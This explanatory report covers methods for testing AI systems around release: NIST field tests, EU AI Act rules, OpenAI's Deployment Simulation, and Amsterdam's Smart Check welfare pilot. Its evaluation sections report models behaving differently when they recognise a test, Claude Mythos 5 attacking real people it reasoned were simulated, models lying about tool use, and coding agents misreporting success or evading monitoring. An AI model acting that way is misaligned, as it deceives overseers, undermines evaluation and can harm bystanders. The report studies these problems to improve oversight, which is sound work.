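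In a staged release, the city gives the tool to one office, then to several, and finally to all of them. If it chooses the order at random, the offices still waiting serve as a comparison group, and no district goes first because its residents are less likely to complain. The plan should include a way to switch the tool off at an office that reports problems. The city has to keep monitoring after the last office joins, since some errors are too rare to appear earlier.

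### NIST's field tests of chatbots

Silent trials work poorly for chatbots, because what a user types next depends on the previous answer. NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) instead uses field testing, in which people use a system for ordinary tasks while researchers record the conversations. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot.

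NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51 red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and 19 field testers made ordinary requests. The field testers could send as many messages as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators also judged the conversations. NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its task.

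| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scripted test showed lower risk than the field test for two applications and much higher risk for the third. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed in the meal plans, that the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. The last explanation is plausible because the script contains a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then a request for a version for someone with coeliac disease, and later, regardless of the application's answers, a complaint that the ingredients include no cheese.

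These figures are useful as a demonstration but provide little information about the applications. The scores have no margins of error, and NIST warns against comparing one application with another. The television users' rating of 5.00 corresponds to the neutral midpoint of the seven-point questionnaire, though Greenberg and colleagues read it as a possible sign of dissatisfaction.

The pilot's 19 testers were also too few to show whether the applications served some groups worse, though NIST's plans say that field testing can reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction does good or harm. Schwartz and colleagues envisage thousands of testers, whose varied prompts would also be hard for a developer to anticipate. Even then, an assigned task differs from a real need. NIST calls the conditions "pseudo-real world", and a tester who receives a meal plan containing nuts doesn't have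 to eat the meal. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning further evaluations of this type.

### What the EU requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect. The data must also suit the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where the system will operate. A benefit tool, which would probably count as high-risk, could fail this requirement if its developers tested it only on files that officers had already found suspicious. But Article 10 sets no sample size or margin of error, so developers can't use it to decide whether 30 wrong applications from a subgroup are enough.

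The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, shows that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a developer must get the national authority's approval for a test plan. The test may last six months and may be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Participants must give informed consent under Article 61 and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement when seeking consent would prevent the test.

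These protections make precise subgroup results harder to obtain. A city with 1,000 applications a month would receive 12,000 in the longest permitted test. About 60 of them would be wrong applications from a subgroup that makes up 10% of applicants, which gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points even if everyone agrees to take part. If people who distrust the authorities refuse more often, the test will also lose some of the applicants who are most important to include. Neither article has separate rules for silent trials, where the case for asking for consent is weaker because the scores can't affect anyone's benefit.

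The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules in July 2026. It expanded real-world testing and added Article 60a, which covers AI in certain regulated products, such as cars and aircraft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the expanded provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. Each country must also have access to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for developing and testing systems. The deadline for this is 2 August 2027, according to a law firm's briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

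The same briefing describes a new Article 4a, which allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The permission also covers some other developers and users. Without these data, the city might be unable to calculate error rates for ethnic groups. But Article 4a does not itself require anyone to look for bias.

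Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 10. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and public benefits. Until then, the city can test its tool on live applicants under Article 60 without a duty under Article 10 to use data that represent them.

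## Can a language model's release be rehearsed on real conversations?

The people in NIST's field tests knew they were taking part in a test. A language model can also often recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than it would with ordinary users. This makes bias tests harder to trust, because a model that recognised a pair of matched résumés as a test could treat the two names equally there but not when an employer used it. Real users' past conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, so OpenAI has tried using them to rehearse a new model's release.

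### Recognising a test and reacting to it

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Other testers counted evaluation awareness differently. Anthropic's own audit counted cases where the model's internal activity linked awareness to a choice, and gave a figure of 43% for the same model and 32% to 36% for three earlier ones, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The testing organisation Apollo Research counted awareness that the model put into words, and found it in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast.

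A high rate of recognition doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed. Even Anthropic's figure doesn't show the direction or size of the effect, which is cheema's main complaint.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Giving it the correct purpose shifted its results in the opposite direction from giving it an incorrect one.

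In a small experiment, telling a newer model that it was in a benchmark greatly reduced its cheating. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that was easy to cheat on, with and without the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line, cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line gives a clue about what the test measures as well as stating that there is one.

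A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is less trustworthy evidence when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

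### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, gives a new model conversations that users had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure that comes down to six steps:

1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
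2. The new model writes the missing reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The developer adds any new faults to its list and freezes a grader for each one. A grader is a fixed set of instructions with which another language model decides whether a reply has the fault.
5. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast for that fault.
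6. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real replies and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked about tenants' rights, then asked for a letter to the landlord. The new model receives both messages and the old model's first answer, and writes only the letter. Because the test stops there, nobody has to guess how the user would have responded to the new letter, a problem that makes silent trials of chatbots unworkable. The researchers tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

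For a fault $c$, write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for its rate when model $X$ answers conversations that users had with model $Y$. Write $r_c(X)$ for its rate in real use once $X$ is released. The error factor of the forecast is

$$\max\left(\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)},\ \frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to Y)}\right)$$

A factor of 1 means the forecast was exact, and a factor of 2 means it was double or half the real rate. A count of zero would make the factor infinite, so the researchers add half a case to every count. Zero flagged replies in 200,000 then counts as a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

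One of the faults is hate, which covers abusive, demeaning or violent content about legally protected groups. When GPT-5.4 answered conversations from GPT-5.2's users, the grader flagged 25.1 replies per 100,000 ($r_{\text{hate}}(5.4 \to 5.2)$). The same simulation with GPT-5.2 gave 14.3, so the forecast was that hate would become more common. It did, with the real rate rising from 17.9 for GPT-5.2 to 39.0 for GPT-5.4. The forecast's error factor was 39.0/25.1, or about 1.6. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's real rate would have given a factor of 2.2.

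### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of fault, including sexual content and false claims of having finished a task. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was fairly close, with a median error factor of 1.5. The GPT-5.4 forecasts below include some of the most and least accurate. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

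| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error factor of forecast | Error factor if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

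The forecast for lying about tools was a success because it predicted a threefold increase that nobody could have inferred from GPT-5.2's record. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. A developer relying on that forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved, but its rate more than tripled.

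OpenAI already had another way to predict such changes. It compares how often each new model fails on hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7 of 13.

Three of those 13 cases concern extremist content. No model produced any on the hard prompts, so the hard-prompt method predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. The simulation was right all three times, but each time the simulated rate moved by only about one flagged reply in 200,000. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard-prompt method in 7 of 10, a much smaller lead for the simulation.

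Overall, the simulation did not beat a forecast of no change. The researchers had decided in advance to score each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if it were true. By that rule, the simulation was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error factor in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The comparison on those 11 categories somewhat favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

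Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because some faults are over 100 times as common as others and almost any sensible forecast would reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of just under 0.9 both for the simulation and for a forecast that assumes the rates would not change.

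The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The researchers filed their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April. The team had not yet looked at the real results, so the new forecasts were blind, but they were made after the release. After seeing the results, the team corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates and another in one of GPT-5.2's rates. As Williams and colleagues say, the final advantage over hard prompts in predicting exact rates (p = 0.047, compared with 0.13 for the March forecasts) therefore doesn't count as confirmation.

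The search for new faults has been tested on only one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release. It was the only new fault of its kind they knew of in these releases, and it was relatively common, so the audit might still miss subtler problems.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because users start different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had later had with GPT-5.4 itself. Leaving out the subscript,

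$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares two sets of conversations in the same simulated environment, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to GPT-5.4's own users, so it measures the effect of the environment. If one fraction is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel, so a forecast can look good by luck.

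The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software and the software ChatGPT uses to generate replies. They say they have since fixed this, but they had not published new checked forecasts to show how much the fix helped.

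Changes in users' conversations are harder to correct for, because the developer can't collect the new model's conversations until people are using it. Using the most recent conversations might help, since fault rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. But a developer can check the environment before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations, and can then distrust the forecast for any fault whose simulated rate is far from the real one.

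Tasks that use tools need a more elaborate simulation. An unreleased model that edits files or sends requests could do real damage during the rehearsal, so the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier responses and read-only network services. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

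### Does the model recognise a replay?

Replayed conversations looked much less like tests than standard evaluations did. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as real use or as an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of records from standard evaluations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made many of the standard evaluations recognizable. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

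The researchers also counted how often the model's reasoning discussed who might be checking its work. This happened in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replays, but in 62% to 76% of tests designed to bring out misbehaviour.

In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun. In a real rehearsal, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that they don't read like its own. The experiment also predates models such as Mythos 5.2, which far more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. A developer would need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

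### A version for outside testers

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models to forecast how often each fault would occur, then compared the forecasts with the real rates. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

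Some forecasts miss by far more than the average error. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outside tester forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 110. Errors were about 37 times as large for six faults connected with tools and longer tasks as for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

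Outside testers also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which some graders rely on to tell a lie from a mistake. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding this reasoning raised the average error factor for dishonesty and similar faults from 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty worsened the most.

WildChat allows comparisons between companies, which can't share users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the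 same order, but it was also an OpenAI model and might share that bias.

Newer public data may help with longer tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public SWE-chat collection. Agents seriously misreported their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about another 2%, allowing for overlap. Outsiders could replay sessions like these, but only a developer with private data can check how well forecasts from such replays match real use, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

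### Do the forecasts measure bias?

None of the 20 categories compares how a model treats different groups of users. The closest is hate, but it counts abusive statements about a group. It would miss a model that gave women more cautious career advice or made more mistakes when answering people who write in a regional dialect.

The overall rates can hide differences between groups of users. GPT-5.4's rate of 322 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies would be the same if a group that wrote 5% of the messages received fabricated facts at a rate of 900 and everyone else at a rate of about 292.

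Differences between groups are hard to measure because OpenAI removes account details and other identifying information before the analysis. This protects users, but it also removes most of what a tester would need to sort them by age, sex or ethnicity. Some users mention these traits in conversation, but they are unlikely to be typical of their group, and guessing from writing style would introduce errors. Different groups also ask about different subjects, which could explain a higher fault rate in one group.

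Failure rates for small groups would be hard to measure even with complete records. A group with 5% of the traffic would account for 10,000 of 200,000 replayed replies. At GPT-5.4's real rates, the graders would flag about 32 fabricated facts in those 10,000 replies, give or take 11, and only about four cases of hate.

Developers could still measure some differences without knowing who the users are. They could split the results by language, which can be identified even after names are removed. They could also replay each conversation twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, as in the résumé experiments. The name swap would miss bias triggered by dialect or by the subjects people raise, and it would require a new grader that compares the quality of two replies instead of checking for forbidden replies.

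That grader could be biased too. Because the same graders produce both the forecast and the real rate, comparing the two won't reveal a mistake that affects both. If a grader misses insults in Somali, it will miss them before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. People who speak the languages concerned should therefore check a sample of the graders' decisions. Detecting faults such as deception also depends on a readable record of the model's reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

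### Who and what is missing from the logs

Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software that calls OpenAI's models directly. These exclusions would probably leave out an employer screening résumés. People may also choose temporary chats for subjects where unequal treatment would hurt most, such as their health or immigration status.

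Recorded conversations also leave out future users. A new model may attract people who had no use for the old one, and people the old model served badly may have stopped using it, leaving few conversations to replay. Before release, a developer could recruit people from both groups to use the new model for their own tasks. This would resemble NIST's field tests, except that participants would bring real needs.

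A rehearsal can also miss rare and severe harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing a single case. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases in that time. The developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

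Adversarial tests look for such harms by giving the model the requests most likely to cause them. They can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it will happen. Williams and colleagues suggest that in future work, developers oversample dangerous conversations and then reweight the results to reflect ordinary use. Reweighting can't reveal a harm that depends on a new ability, such as making payments, because no old conversation involves that ability, but red teamers can try to misuse the payment tool before any customer has it.

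## What did Amsterdam learn from testing a welfare model on real applications?

The benefit tool in the earlier sections is invented, but Amsterdam built a real one much like it, called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch). The city tested it on past applications, corrected a bias against migrants and then ran it on live cases in 2023. In that pilot the model was biased in the opposite direction, and the city ended the project.

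### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the enforcement department if it looks suspicious. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the payment may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from the city's policy adviser Harry Bodaar in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

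Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' initial review of applications. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in more of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

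The model was an explainable boosting machine, which builds its score mainly by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised it. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. But the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that a model can still discriminate through neutral-looking inputs linked to such traits.

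The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. The labels were also unrepresentative. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training files were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary cases.

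### The benefit recipients object

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the Council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the Council objected that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city lacked transparency and democratic control over such algorithms, and that the use of personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find. In its letter, the Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

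The developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but they carried on with the project. The Council stopped taking part.

### The first bias test and the correction

Amsterdam ran its first model in May 2022, on applications from the previous 11 months. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

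How large the gap looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

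The city chose the second row, known as the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, in the third row, they were 70% more likely. If $p$ is the share of a group labelled worth investigating, the two measures are related by

$$\text{false positive share} = \text{false positive rate} \times (1-p)$$

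The figures in the table imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as innocent, so a smaller share could be wrongly flagged, which made the gap look smaller. If officers had been too quick to label migrants as suspicious, their mistakes would have shrunk the gap further. The city's measure has a practical advantage over the false positive rate because the city can calculate it using verdicts on flagged applications alone.

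To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each training file counted. Suppose each group has 1,000 files, and 600 of the non-Western files but only 500 of the Western ones are labelled "worth investigating". Weighting these files by about 0.92 and 1.10 respectively makes each set count as 550. The developers also gave more weight to non-Western files labelled as not worth investigating, and less to Western files with that label. After this, an input that only signals nationality no longer helps the model predict the label.

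The correction worked on the test data. Almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this got worse after the change.

### Advice before the pilot

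The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also says it consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam. The lab's director, Sennay Ghebreab, told the journalists that a model trained on old investigations can inherit the investigators' biases.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had advised the city informally for nearly two years. He wrote to officials that reweighting might help migrants as a whole while the model still treated migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, unfairly. Such bias would be hard to find because a pilot would include few people from each smaller group.

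De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, an issue that no test result could settle.

| Objection | Could better data answer it? | What the city did before the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Age and some other inputs discriminate (Participation Council) | Largely, by removing them and testing again | Removed them |
| Old investigations carry officers' biases (Ghebreab) | Partly, with new verdicts on randomly chosen applications | Tested for bias and reweighted the files |
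| Smaller groups may still be treated unfairly (de Zwart) | Partly, with many more cases | Corrected for nationality only |
| Using everyone's data to find a few cases is disproportionate (Participation Council) | Only the part about how many cases there are | Took more care to show responsible use of data |
| The city should not judge people this way (de Zwart, Participation Council) | No | Went ahead |

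The city could have replied to the fourth objection that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so there was more to find than 3%. How much loss of privacy this would justify is a political question. In the last objection, De Zwart seems to oppose treating people as suspects because of a prediction, rather than prediction itself, because he suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That algorithm would also profile residents.

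In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) agrees that statistics alone cannot establish whether a difference in treatment is justified. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, published in Cursor, Weerts partly accepts Amnesty International's view that the Dutch government should stop using such systems, but thinks they could work in some cases.

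### The pilot on live applications

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. *Researchworthiness*, the project's official entry in the Algorithm Register, dates the pilot to April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An enforcement officer then checked whether the flag was justified, a second officer investigated if it was, and a third employee made the final decision. Staff could still refer an unflagged application for investigation.

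The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Applicants with children also fared worse, a disparity the city had not checked for.

Openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot more favourably than Lighthouse Reports does, reporting better performance than the old method, fewer false positives and an inconclusive bias analysis. Lighthouse's account of the results deserves more weight because it designed its own tests, which the city ran on the real data. However, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

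The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was nothing to compare it with directly. The Algorithm Register's description may explain the contradiction, since officers reviewed applications only after the model had flagged them and so were not screening independently.

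Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose half of the training files and 7% of live applications were worth investigating, and that the model's scores were accurate on the training files. If the two sets otherwise resembled each other, a score $s$ would correspond to a real chance $r$, where

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93}$$

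A score of 0.56 would then mean a real chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

### Why did the bias change direction?

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The developers had reweighted the model since the first test, and it was scoring applications from a different year, but how much either change contributed is unknown.

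The correction for nationality may have gone too far. The developers had chosen the weights using files very different from ordinary applications, and Weerts warns that such methods often ignore the cause of a gap. But overcorrection doesn't easily explain why the gap between men and women also reversed, since the developers had made no correction for gender. Reweighting could have affected the gender gap indirectly, as it did the parenthood gap.

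The gap could also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A difference at least that large would appear in about 15% of such pilots even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that share would be about 4%.

The officers' judgements may also have affected the result. The pilot showed the same pattern as the city's earlier check on its caseworkers, and in both cases staff decided which flags were wrong. If they confirmed suspicions about migrants and men more readily, fewer of those flags would count as mistakes, and the process would appear biased against Dutch people and women. But the same habit should have affected the first test, where migrants and men fared worse. The city could test this explanation by asking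 officers to judge a sample of files with names, sex and nationality hidden.

### How the project ended

In October 2023, the city's executive accepted that it should decide questions of fairness itself and discuss with the city council how certain it must be that an algorithm is unbiased. It was responding to a report on algorithms by the Amsterdam audit office (City of Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The elected council had had little say over Smart Check. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, first learned of the project in March 2023, after the city had been working on it for years.

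In early November de Zwart recommended ending the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. After a technical session in March, the city council agreed on 17 April 2024 to end the pilot and further development. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

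### Success or failure?

Amsterdam can reasonably claim that its testing worked. The pilot exposed problems that the tests on old applications had missed, and the city ended the pilot after about 1,600 cases. The national government had handled an earlier algorithm far worse, wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* treats the case as a failure because the city followed the usual advice on responsible AI and still got a biased, ineffective system. The Participation Council had called for the project to end more than a year before the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam credits the Council with a crucial role, and its advice did change the model's inputs. But Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because of its results. If the model had treated groups equally and found more errors, the city would probably have continued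 despite the Council's basic objection. It would have been better if the elected council had decided whether to score applicants at all before the developers spent years on how to do it.

The Council expected discrimination, but the published accounts don't suggest that it predicted which groups the pilot would disadvantage. One project can't show whether reweighting usually fails in practice, or whether benefit recipients foresee problems better than consultants do. Answering either question would require comparing many projects, including some that reviewers opposed but that worked well.

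Amsterdam's welfare checks remained biased after the city ended Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

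## What can reviewers inside and outside the organisation each find?

Reviewers differ in their access to the system, independence from its developers, knowledge of the setting, and power to delay or stop a release. These differences affect what they find and what happens to their findings. Amsterdam's developers could open every file used to train Smart Check, and their employer could stop the project at any time. The Participation Council could not open the files or stop the project, but its members were free to say that the city should not build the model at all.

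| | Employee | Auditor the company hires | Uninvited outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually data, code, documents and colleagues | Whatever the contract allows | Usually only the outputs any customer can get |
| Independence | Low, since the company sets the reviewer's pay and career | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | High, though the company may threaten legal action |
| Knowledge of the setting | Knows how the product works, but may never have met the people it affects | Varies | May live with the results, but has to guess how the system works |
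| Power over release | Real, if managers listen | Only what a contract or law provides | Publicity, usually after release |

These are only tendencies. For example, the National Physical Laboratory had good access to the police face-search software and no stake in selling it, but the government had commissioned the tests and took months to publish the results.

### An internal audit from start to finish

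*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides an internal audit into five stages. One example is an invented company that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

1. Scoping: the auditors ask what the smile detector is for, whom it might harm and which of the developer's stated principles apply.
2. Mapping: they list who built each part, interview those people and start a table of possible failures, a method from aircraft and medical-device engineering. The booth may not work for some people with autism, or for people whose culture expects a serious face in a formal photograph.
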